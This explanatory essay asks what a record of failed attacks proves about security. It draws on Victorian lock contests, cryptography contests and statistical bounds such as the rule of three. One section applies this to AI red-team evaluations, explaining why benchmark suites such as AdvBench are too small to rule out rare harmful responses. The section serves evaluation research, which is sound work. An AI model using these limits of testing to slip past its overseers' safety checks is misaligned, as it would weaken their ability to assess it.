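# What a count of failed attacks can say about security against adaptive adversaries

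## What could a record of failed attacks show?

Makers of locks, ciphers, software and AI models often argue that their products are secure because many people have attacked them and nobody has succeeded. In ordinary testing this is a good argument. A bridge that has carried ten thousand lorries will very probably carry the next one. But people who attack a security system study it, and they can choose their method, learn from what went wrong, and come back in ten years with better tools. How much a run of failed attacks shows under those conditions is partly a question of logic and partly one of statistics, and different fields have answered it differently.

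### The lock in the window

One of the earliest well-documented cases concerns a padlock that Joseph Bramah, a London locksmith, displayed in his Piccadilly shop window with a notice offering 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to pick or open it. Antique Box's *Bramah's 'Challenge Lock'* and Linda Hall Library both date the lock to 1790, but Bramah's successors put its age in 1851 at nearly forty years. In the summer of 1851, Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith in London for the Great Exhibition, took up the offer. Three arbitrators gave him thirty days, and on 23 August he showed two of them the open lock. By the arbitrators' count, he had spent 51 hours in the room with it over 16 days. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Lock* (1860) gives 19 hours, but the arbitrators were closer to the event.

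The decades of display amounted to at most one failed attack, but until then they had passed for proof of security. An 1851 newspaper item reprinted in Cabinet (2006) recalled that the English had thought Bramah's locks, and those of his rival Chubb, "quite as impregnable as Gibraltar". Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, a history of Victorian lock-picking contests, lists one challenger before Hobbs, an unnamed mechanic who failed in 1817 after a week. The firm seems to have forgotten him. Its statement, relayed by Price in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, was that the lock had stood in the window all that time without anyone attempting an experiment.

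After the defeat, the firm improved the lock and renewed the offer. This time many people came forward, and Antique Box quotes the firm as saying it took the lock down again to stop "the idle applications of men and boys". If the firm had let them all try, the count of failures would have grown quickly but added hardly any evidence that the lock was secure.

The lock also contained 18 sliders, small plates that the right key pushes to the right depths. Antique Box gives the odds against opening such a lock without its key as 479 million to one for 12 sliders and 6.2 billion to one for 13. By the same rule, the odds for 18 are about 6.4 million billion to one, and a person who tried one arrangement a second would need some 200 million years to try them all. These odds are correct for an attacker who guesses blindly, but Hobbs kept pressure on the mechanism and felt how single sliders resisted,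 which let him work on them one at a time. He also recorded his measurements so that he could resume each morning where he had stopped.

An *attacker* is anyone who tries to make a system do what its owner wants to prevent. An *attempt* is one try at breaking the system, such as one key, one password guess, one input to a program or one prompt to a language model. A *campaign* is a series of attempts by one attacker or team, each informed by the last, so Hobbs's sixteen days were one campaign. An *adaptive adversary* is an attacker who chooses each attempt based on the defence and earlier results. A *threat model* describes what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend.

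The dispute after Hobbs's success was about the threat model. Bramah's firm protested that he had screwed a fixed apparatus to the woodwork around the lock, which no burglar could do to an iron door without being discovered. Encyclopaedia Britannica made the opposite complaint, that thieves do not follow the rules of a challenge and that a lock that resists every gentle method is of little use if a rough one destroys it. Churchill thinks both complaints were fair, because the contests tested picking more harshly than any burglar would but hardly tested burglary.

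### What "it survived" might mean

People use the sentence "it survived N attacks" to support at least four different claims, which need different evidence.

The strongest claim is that the system has no flaw. A single successful attack refutes it, and failed attacks can establish it only if they cover everything an attacker could do. That is feasible for a three-digit bicycle lock, if the attacker can only try combinations, and for little else. Otherwise the claim needs a proof, and the proof needs assumptions about the attacker.

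A much more modest claim is that attempts of a certain kind rarely succeed. A long run of failures can support this claim by putting an upper bound on the success rate, provided the attempts were a fair sample of that kind. Anyone who makes the claim has to describe the kind and give some reason to expect that the next attempts will belong to it. If a thousand passers-by had tried keys in Bramah's lock and failed, the result would have been evidence about passers-by trying keys, but not about skilled lock-pickers.

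Another kind of claim is that breaking the system takes more than a certain amount of time, money or skill. The evidence for such a claim is how much time and money attackers spent and how skilled they were. The number of attackers matters much less. The failure of 1817 shows that a week of one mechanic's time was not enough to open the Bramah lock, but Hobbs opened it in 51 hours. An unclaimed reward is also evidence, if people able to win it knew of it and wanted it. Breaking a system also takes less effort once somebody has done it. According to Encyclopaedia Britannica, Hobbs afterwards repeated the opening three times within an hour in front of the arbitrators, and its writer watched him open a newer Bramah lock, with eight sliders, in four minutes.

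A buyer usually wants to know whether the system will hold against future attackers for some period. No past record can settle that without a further argument that future attackers will know, want and spend roughly what past ones did. That argument would have been weak for the Bramah lock, as a well-read locksmith could have seen. Encyclopaedia Britannica points out that its own previous edition had described picking by feel nearly thirty years earlier. Bramah's workshop had added false notches to the sliders in 1817 to defeat that method, and most people considered the matter settled. Encyclopaedia Britannica concluded that Bramah himself had thought something impossible because he could not see how to do it.

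### Why nobody can observe security

The problem with the boldest claim is not limited to locks. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gives a short proof of this in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016). He divides everything that protects an asset, such as a password or a program, into things that will avoid bad outcomes and things that will not. A break-in shows that something belongs to the second group. But the owner wants protection indefinitely, and a break-in that has not happened yet may still happen later, so no observation at any time can show that something belongs to the first group. Herley calls a set *untestable* if nobody can ever observe that something is a member of it, and the set of secure systems is untestable in this sense.

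The proof holds for any definition of security that rules out certain future events and sets no time limit. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those fifteen years do not refute a critic who predicts that somebody will eventually guess it.

Herley's main target was security advice. To refute the rule that everyone must do X to be secure, someone would have to show a system that is secure without X, and nobody can prove that a system is secure. So rules accumulate and nothing removes them. He cites a calculation that a person who followed the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi. An IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*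 (2017), shows more plainly what this means for failed attacks. Herley imagines an owner who says the best security people have examined a computer and pronounced it impenetrable. Herley can still call it insecure, and the owner cannot prove him wrong.

He considers several ways around this. A designer can list goals and observe whether the system meets them, but an attacker may use a method that is not on the list. A cryptographer can prove that a break is impossible under certain assumptions about what attackers can do, but the proof doesn't apply if those assumptions are false. Or one can drop the yes-or-no question of whether a system is secure and compare how often people with and without a safeguard come to harm. If the two groups do equally well, however, that may only mean that attackers found an easier way in, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the comparison.

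A better reply to the asymmetry is to limit the security claim to a fixed period. Herley restricts the result to claims without a stated interval, and he recommends naming the conditions under which a safeguard ought to make a visible difference. The terms of 1851 turned "unpickable" into the claim that Hobbs, working only through the keyhole, would not open the lock within thirty days. If one fixes the period, the attacker and the budget, events can confirm "it will hold" as well as refute it.

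This works only if the conditions are precise. Herley's example of a vague one is "a sufficiently motivated attacker", since after any failed attack a critic can reply that the attacker was not motivated enough. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot compare this to the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge, which no counterexample can refute because nobody has defined "true". Somebody must also attack the lock and spend the budget, because a month without attempts tests nothing. And the parties have to agree beforehand on what counts as a break. Herley assumes that everyone recognises a bad outcome when it occurs, but Churchill quotes commentators who went on affirming the "practical invulnerability" of the Bramah lock after Hobbs had opened it in 1851.

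A claim with all its terms fixed also covers very little. If Hobbs had failed, the public would have learned something about one man, one lock and one month. Anyone who wanted to know about another locksmith, or about 1852, would still have had to generalise. I think most readers will agree that the reply to Herley is sound only for what it covers. It makes part of the question answerable, but getting from that part to the buyer's worry takes a separate judgement.

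Programmers know a version of the asymmetry from the computer scientist Dijkstra, who wrote in his 1970 "Notes on Structured Programming" that testing can show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence". This is mostly because there are too many possible inputs to check. A program that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them, and a machine that checked a billion every second would need around 10²² years. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra allowed for exceptions in the same work, since a tester can in principle run every input to a function that accepts only finitely many.

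The gap between tested and untested inputs matters more when a system has attackers. Ordinary users run into rare bugs by chance, so a bug that random testing misses is often one they will seldom encounter. An attacker deliberately searches for such a bug and only needs to find it once.

### Tests that would have found the flaw

The same applies outside security. ASECOLab, a security research site, compares it to physicist Richard Feynman's remark that a scientific theory which has agreed with every experiment so far is "simply not proved wrong", rather than right. Yet physicists trust some unrefuted theories far more than others, and they have reasons for doing so.

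The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a theory gains credit, which he called *corroboration*, by surviving serious attempts to refute it, and not by being compatible with whatever happens. He left open how to measure seriousness. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, says Popper promoted but "never cashed out" this idea, and offers a statistical way to do so. In her account, the *severity* of a test that a claim has passed is the probability that the test would have found flaws in the claim if there had been any. If little or nothing was done that could have exposed a flaw, the claim has not passed a severe test, however often it passed.

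How much a failed attack shows depends on how likely the attacker was to find a flaw if one existed. If a team of experts would find a certain kind of flaw nine times in ten when it is present, the team's failure is strong evidence against that kind of flaw, because the team would miss it only one time in ten. If a casual entrant would find the same flaw one time in twenty, the entrant's failure means very little, since the entrant would miss the flaw 95 per cent of the time. How much ten such failures show depends on how independent the attempts were. Ten entrants who work independently have a combined chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, of finding the flaw. If all ten try exactly the same thing, and it either works for all of them or for none, the chance is still 5 per cent.

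According to *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025), the test should be likely to find evidence of a flaw if there is one, and only then. With attacks, missed flaws are a bigger worry than false alarms, because a successful break can usually be repeated in front of witnesses.

A test can be weak even when the attacker is skilled. In 1854 Hobbs spent 24 hours in Manchester failing to pick a lock by Edwin Cotterill of Birmingham, and the lock became famous for having beaten him. He had prepared for an earlier version, and this one contained a second ring that he knew nothing about. Encyclopaedia Britannica argued that the failure proved only that he had been taken by surprise. That is slightly too strong, because by Cotterill's printed account Hobbs examined the additions afterwards, admitted that he did not then see how to pick such a lock, and declined to try, which is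 some evidence that it was difficult. But the 24 hours were a poor test of the new design. Five years later Hobbs claimed to have picked one of Cotterill's locks in private, which Cotterill disputed, alleging a poor specimen and prior access.

Mayo's idea is hard to apply to security. Judging how severe a test was means asking how it would have behaved if things had been otherwise. Mayo (2022) states in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* that this involves considering other possible outcomes and "various alternatives". A statistician testing a drug can list the alternatives (no effect, a small effect or a large one), but nobody can list all the ways in which a lock or a program might be weak. A figure such as nine in ten therefore always applies to a kind of flaw that somebody has thought of, and a test can be severe for one kind and nearly worthless for another. The false notches of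 1817 may well have defeated everyone who tried the old method in the old way, but they only slowed down Hobbs, who had a better version of it.

Severity also differs from probability, as Mayo insists, because a claim can be probable and still badly tested. A buyer may reasonably expect a new lock from an excellent workshop to be good before anyone has attacked it. That confidence comes from knowledge of the makers and the design, so it would be a mistake to credit it to the absence of break-ins.

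### Cracking contests

*The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998) is the best-known criticism of arguments from failed attacks. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who then ran a security consultancy, was tired of companies that offered a prize for breaking their product and advertised the unclaimed prize as proof of strength. He gave three reasons why an unclaimed prize doesn't prove this, each describing a way a weak product could easily survive the contest.

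Schneier's first objection was that the contests were unfair. Cryptanalysts, people who study how to break ciphers, normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they count partial weaknesses as results. Contest organisers often kept the design secret and accepted only a complete break from whatever material they chose to supply. In the mid-1980s the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize for recovering its contents. Cryptographers went on to break FEAL repeatedly by several methods, and Schneier reports general agreement that it was badly flawed, but nobody won the contest. This is close to a direct measurement of the test's severity, because the cipher was weak and the contest did not detect it. The contest did support the narrow claim that nobody had recovered that file under those rules and reported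 it, but that was of little interest to a buyer of the cipher.

He also objected that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each work 100 hours, he asked, does that make 1,000 hours of analysis, or did they all try the same things, and were they competent? The organiser usually cannot answer these questions, so cannot tell whether the contest resembled the 40 per cent case above or the 5 per cent one.

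Schneier's last reason was money. At $125 an hour, which he called conservative, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of a competent cryptanalyst's time, and he thought that was not enough even to dig through the code. A $100,000 prize pays for about 20 weeks, and a $1 million prize for about four years. An analyst who takes up the challenge may also find nothing, come second, or have a sponsor who refuses to pay. Schneier compared such contests to offering $10,000 to whoever broke into his house and stole a book from the shelf. If nobody did it, perhaps no capable burglar had heard of the offer, or perhaps one had got in, looked around, and decided to return when there was something better to take.

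*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list the same month, turned that last possibility into a fourth reason. Some people who can break a product will keep quiet because they can profit more by using the knowledge after it ships. This damages the record more than the other objections do, because they concern only how much an accurate count of failures is worth. If successful attackers stay silent, the count itself is wrong, and this is most likely for products that protect something valuable.

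Schneier concluded that his imaginary burglary contest "proved nothing", but his reasons don't support so strong a verdict on contests in general. They show that most contests have low severity, which is a matter of degree. He also allowed exceptions. He called the company RSA's challenges to factor large numbers or search for keys by brute force fair and good, because researchers already cared about those problems and the prize merely drew attention to them. He defended his own firm's $10,000 prize for the best criticism of its cipher Twofish, arguing that the design was fully public and any kind of weakness could win.

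He instead trusted the amount of analysis a system had received, over years or decades, from people with their own motives for studying it. That is a better guide than an unclaimed prize, because these people see the design, can publish partial results, and build reputations by finding faults. But his question about the contestants also applies to hours of expert study. Ten cryptanalysts with the same training and techniques may spend a decade failing in the same way.

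## How much do N failures show if attempts are independent?

Schneier wanted to know whether contestants had all tried the same things. Suppose instead that every attempt is a fresh draw from one large stock of possible attempts, every draw has the same chance p of succeeding, and no result affects the next. Real attackers do not work like this, because they learn. But the arithmetic for independent attempts is exact, and it gives a long run of failures nearly as much weight as they could have.

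### The rule of three

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 per cent, 100 attempts have a 37 per cent chance of producing no success, and 500 attempts have a chance of less than 1 per cent. So 500 failures with no successes are good reason to think that p is below 1 per cent, but 100 are not.

To turn this into a bound, the tester picks a chance small enough to disregard, usually 5 per cent, and looks for the value of p at which a clean record would be exactly that improbable:

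(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This is the *rule of three*, and the value of p is the *zero-failure bound*, the highest success rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with no successes in N attempts. (The name makes sense to engineers, for whom a "failure" is a failure of the system and so a success for the attacker.)

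The rule became popular in medicine. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits it to two papers from the early 1980s, one of which applied it to a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10 per cent and the exact answer is 9.5 per cent.

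The exact answer is the upper limit of the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which was published in 1934 and works for any number of successes. This limit is the success rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have only a small chance of occurring, here 5 per cent. The lower limit is defined the same way for counts as high as the observed one, or higher. With no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For 520 failed attempts, the upper limit is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. A two-sided interval splits the 5 per cent between its ends, which raises the upper limit to 0.71 per cent.

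The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is over repeated tests. If the true rate were 0.57 per cent, one test in twenty would still have no successful attacks, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the rate was lower. The figure does not mean that this particular system's rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound.

*Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (Li, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to side-channel attacks on processors. These attacks recover a secret from traces such as the time a computation takes, and they work on some runs but not others. In the paper's example, a defender adds random noise and wants 99 per cent confidence that an attacker has less than a 1 per cent chance of success within a minute. By the formula, 459 simulated one-minute attacks without a success would be enough.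 The attack must be a known one, and the attacker must keep to a fixed strategy. The strategy can branch according to what she observes, but she cannot switch to a different one.

### When attackers try more often than testers

The bound applies to a single attempt, but a system's owner has to worry about every attempt attackers will ever make. The probability of at least one success in M further attempts at the same rate is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If the true rate behind the 520 failures equals the bound of 0.57 per cent, attackers have an even chance of breaking the system within 120 further attempts and a 95 per cent chance within 520.

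At the bound, if testers have made N failed attempts and attackers will make M, the chance of a break is 1 − 0.05^(M/N), which depends only on the ratio of M to N. Attackers who make a tenth as many attempts as the testers still have up to a 26 per cent chance of success. To be 95 per cent confident that the attackers' total chance of success is no more than 5 per cent, an owner needs about 58.4 failed attempts by testers for every attempt the attackers will make, or about 584,000 for 10,000 attacks.

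The true success rate may be far below the bound. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds on average, 520 attempts will all fail 95 per cent of the time, and if no attempt can succeed, they will always all fail. The 520 failures are therefore compatible with very different levels of risk. Over the next 10,000 attempts, a break is nearly certain if the true rate is at the bound, has a 63 per cent chance if the rate is one in 10,000, and is impossible if the rate is zero.

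### Laplace's rule and its prior

A confidence bound does not give the probability that the next attack will succeed. To calculate that, a tester needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p was before the test, and then updates it on the results. The mathematician Laplace took every value of p between 0 and 1 to be equally likely beforehand. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the history of the resulting rule: if something has happened on every one of N occasions, it will happen on the next with probability (N + 1)/(N + 2). Under this rule, the *hazard*, the chance that the next attempt succeeds given that all N earlier ones failed, is 1/(N + 2), or one in 522 after 520 failures.

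The derivation takes two steps. Averaged over all values of p, the chance that N attempts all fail is the integral of (1 − p)^N from 0 to 1, which is 1/(N + 1). The chance that N + M attempts all fail is 1/(N + M + 1) by the same integral. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that M more attempts fail, given that N have already failed:

(N + 1)/(N + M + 1)

With M = 1 this is Laplace's rule. With M = N it is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which is barely more than one half. So after 520 failures, the chance that the next 520 attempts all fail is about even, and the same is true for a million failures and the next million attempts. Zabell shows that the result stays the same if the stock of possible attempts is finite and the tester never repeats one, provided every possible number of successes in the stock was equally likely at the start.

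Laplace's own example was 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, from which he put the odds of another the next day at 1,826,214 to one. Zabell thinks Laplace may have been ridiculed more for this than for any other statement. But by the same rule, the odds that the sun will rise every day for another 5,000 years are only about even, which seems much too low.

*J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who used Laplace's rule to calculate that after 100 confirming cases, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next thousand all agreeing with them. De Morgan called such probabilities of agreement minima, which other knowledge could raise. The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that Laplace's result "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". The problem is the uniform prior, which assigns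 zero probability to there being no exceptions at all.

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a prior probability of one half to the possibility that the rate is exactly zero, and spread the other half evenly over all the rates. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculate that, with this prior, ten confirming cases give a 96 per cent chance that the next eleven will agree, compared with 50 per cent under Laplace's rule. After 520 failed attacks, Haldane's prior gives a 99.9 per cent chance that the next 520 will also fail.

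The same record can thus support anything from even odds to near-certainty, depending only on what the observer believed before the test. Haldane's prior is well justified for the sunrise because we know a lot about why the sun rises. Justifying it for a security system would require an argument that attempts of this kind cannot work, for instance because a key of the wrong size will not enter the lock. Without such an argument, an owner who starts with a one-half probability that attempts never succeed has assumed most of what the test was meant to show.

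There is also no neutral prior to fall back on. Statisticians call several priors noninformative, and the choice among them hardly matters with plenty of data, but Winkler and colleagues show that it matters a great deal when the count is zero. In their example, a new dye for X-ray patients has caused no serious reactions in 167 people, while the old dye caused them in about 15 of every 10,000. The uniform prior gives an upper 95 per cent limit of 1.8 per cent on the reaction rate, practically the same as the rule of three, but other noninformative priors can put the limit arbitrarily close to zero. A prior based on experience with the old dye gives 0.11 per cent.

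They also warn against using the bound as an estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after some 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3 per cent. The cautious-looking figure therefore understated the danger by a factor of three. A buyer of security products could make a similar mistake. If one product has survived 100 attempts and another 10,000, their bounds are about 3 per cent and 0.03 per cent. The bounds differ because the second product was tested more, which is no evidence that it is a hundred times harder to break.

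### The likelihood ratio of a clean record

People with different priors can still agree on how much a result should change their odds that a system is weak. The *likelihood ratio* measures this change, and is the probability of the result if the system is weak divided by its probability if the system is strong. Multiplying the prior odds of weakness by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them and a ratio of one tenth divides them by ten.

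Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the ratio to work out what tests of language models can establish when testers send a model N prompts and none draws a harmful response. In Kaur's main comparison the weak model gives harmful responses at a rate p and the strong model at half that rate. The ratio for a clean record is then

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^N

With 520 prompts and p at 1 per cent, the weak model is 0.07 times as likely to pass as the strong one, so a pass turns even odds into odds of about 14 to 1 that the model is the strong one. With p at 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77, and a pass turns even odds into 1.3 to 1. When harmful responses are that rare, both models would probably pass, so passing hardly distinguishes them.

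Kaur turns the formula round to find how many independent prompts, all without a harmful response, a tester needs at each rate:

| What the clean record should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is weak | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
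| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each time the rate falls tenfold, the test has to grow tenfold. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most that a test could reasonably include. At that size, a test with no harmful responses cannot halve the odds if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The figures for the odds also depend on defining "strong" as half the rate. If "strong" instead meant that the model never responds harmfully, about half as many prompts would be enough.

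The same method shows when a single success is stronger evidence than a clean record. For 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at a rate of 1.33 in 1,000, and below that rate the success is stronger. At 1 in 1,000, a single harmful response multiplies the odds of weakness by 1.54, while a clean record divides them by only 1.3. As the rate falls further, the first factor approaches 2 and the second approaches 1, which means a clean record provides almost no evidence.

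Above the crossing point, Kaur calls the clean record the stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4 at a rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a weak model would give about five harmful responses to 520 prompts and a strong one between two and three. A single harmful response therefore already favours the strong model, as Kaur acknowledges, and a clean record favours it more. The comparison concerns only which of two rates is the true one. If the question is whether anyone can get the harmful output at all, one success that testers can reproduce nearly settles it, while a clean record of any practical length provides almost no evidence.

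Kaur then audits eight evaluation suites, fixed sets of prompts or questions that developers cite as evidence of safety. The largest has 2,100 items, and two widely cited ones, AdvBench and HarmBench, have 520 and 400. A model that responds harmfully to 1 per cent of prompts would have less than a 5 per cent chance of giving no harmful responses on each of seven of the suites. None of the eight is large enough to meet that standard for a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59 per cent of the time. The suites are worse at comparing models. If one model has a harm rate of 1 per cent and another 0.5 per cent, a test with AdvBench would detect the difference only 23 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

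Although it is called an audit, Kaur's analysis used only the number of items in each suite. Kaur assumed the harm rates from sparse published estimates and applied the same rates to every suite, although one of the eight measures needless refusals and another consists of multiple-choice questions. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and goes back to the medical papers of the 1980s. The table is still useful because testers can look up, before they run a test, what a clean result would allow them to claim.

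### Near-duplicate attempts

All these numbers are for independent attempts. But testers often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, and prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of correlation with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of attempts per template, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. Dividing N by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

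Suppose that 520 prompts come from 26 templates with 20 variants each. If the correlation ρ between variants of the same template is only 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 179 independent ones, which raises the zero-failure bound from 0.57 to about 1.7 per cent. If ρ is 1, the tester has effectively made 26 attempts, and the bound is 11 per cent. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in the zero-failure formula is only an approximation, and recommends modelling the dependence statistically instead. Still, assuming independence makes the bound too low, because correlated attempts make a clean record more likely at any given attack success rate.

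Kaur also gives an example of a published count that is hard to interpret. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 test prompts. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and the report does not give the number that were harmful. That number would have been more useful, since users receive responses. For similar reasons, Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

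### Rates too low to test

Engineers working on software for aircraft and nuclear plants met these limits long before anyone tested chatbots. They were concerned with accidents rather than attacks, but the arithmetic is the same, with program failures in place of successful attacks and hours of running in place of attempts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, or one in about 114,000 years. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of this kind had prompted the paper. The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

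Littlewood and Strigini derive a version of Laplace's result for time. If a program has run for some period without failing, and the observer had no useful beliefs beforehand, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is one half. An observer would therefore have to watch a program run for 10⁹ hours without failing to have even odds that it will do so for another 10⁹ hours.

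In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) instead calculated how long a test would have to run to catch one failure. For a program with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is 1.14 million years. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would shorten it to 114 years, but the systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

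The exception is a system that receives few inputs in service and can be tested quickly. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli put the expected testing time at 1.32 years. If attempts are independent, owners of security systems can get the same effect by limiting the number of guesses a day, which lowers M and so raises the ratio of tests to attacks without further testing.

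Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding the long test. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the rate of improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

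The other way is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes the majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones. An owner who multiplies the break-in rates of two safeguards also assumes independence. To check that assumption, testers would have to attack both safeguards together, for as long as it would take to test the combined system directly.

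The conclusion also depends on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer would have to believe in advance to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer has to start with a 46 per cent probability that it will last that long, so the 1,000 hours raise the probability by only four percentage points. Confidence in very low failure rates therefore has to come mostly from other evidence, such as how the program was designed or the record of similar products, and they doubt that such evidence is usually strong enough.

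According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. British guidelines for nuclear power went further and prohibited assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating even that failure rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. A plant that needs a lower rate has to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms.

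## What changes when each attack learns from the last?

Hobbs built on his measurements from day to day, so his chance of opening the Bramah lock was much better on the last day than on the first. Most serious attackers work like this, which violates the rule of three's assumption that attempts are independent, though part of the rule still holds.

### A bound without independence

Suppose that at every attempt, whatever has happened so far, the attacker's chance of success is at least q. The attempts can depend on one another in any way. The first attempt then fails with probability at most 1 − q. If it fails, the second also fails with probability at most 1 − q, because the assumption covers every possible history. Multiplying these probabilities for N attempts gives

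P(all N attempts fail) ≤ (1 − q)^N

The two sides are equal for independent attempts with a constant success rate, so learning only changes "equals" to "at most". After 520 failures, the right-hand side is 5 per cent when q is 0.57 per cent, as before.

The bound also follows from a more general result about gambling. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened, is never higher than its current value. The wealth of a gambler who can only place fair or unfavourable bets is one example. Here, the gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything on each attack failing. A failed attack multiplies the money by 1/(1 − q), and a successful one reduces it to zero. If every attack has at least probability q of succeeding, every bet is fair or unfavourable.

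*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how well such a gambler can do. If the wealth starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *SCARCE* (2026) contains a short proof. If the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, the average wealth is still at most 1, because no stopping rule makes an unfavourable game profitable. If more than a share α of gamblers reached 1/α, the average would be higher than 1. The chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent. After N failed attacks the gambler has 1/(1 − q)^N pounds, and setting this equal to 20 gives the zero-failure bound again.

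The gambling version lets testers check the result after every attempt, stop when they like, and carry on after a few successful attacks. Singh (2026) uses it to test AI agents in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. The tester names a reference rate of violations, p₀, and a higher rate to exclude, q. A trial without a violation multiplies the wealth by (1 − p₀)/(1 − q), and a trial with one multiplies it by p₀/q. In one of Singh's experiments p₀ was 22.5 per cent and q was 88 per cent, so three clean trials multiplied the wealth by about 269. This passed the threshold of 160, which corresponds to an error probability of 1 in 160. Excluding a violation rate of 88 per cent is a weak result, and Singh does not propose it as a safety standard, but the error probability is valid even if the attacker adapts between trials. If p₀ is zero, the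 test reduces to the bound for an unbroken run of failures.

### The attack nobody tried

At 95 per cent confidence, 520 failures rule out only the possibility that every attempt had at least a 0.57 per cent chance of success. Some attempts may have had a much higher chance and others none.

Letting the payout vary makes the gambling argument slightly sharper. Suppose the true chance of success at attempt i, given the history, is r_i, and a failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − r_i). By Ville's inequality, the money still has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20. So, except in at most one case in twenty, the chances of success of all the failed attempts add up to less than 3, and their average is less than 3/N. The rule of three therefore holds for adaptive attackers as a bound on the average chance of success over the attempts they made.

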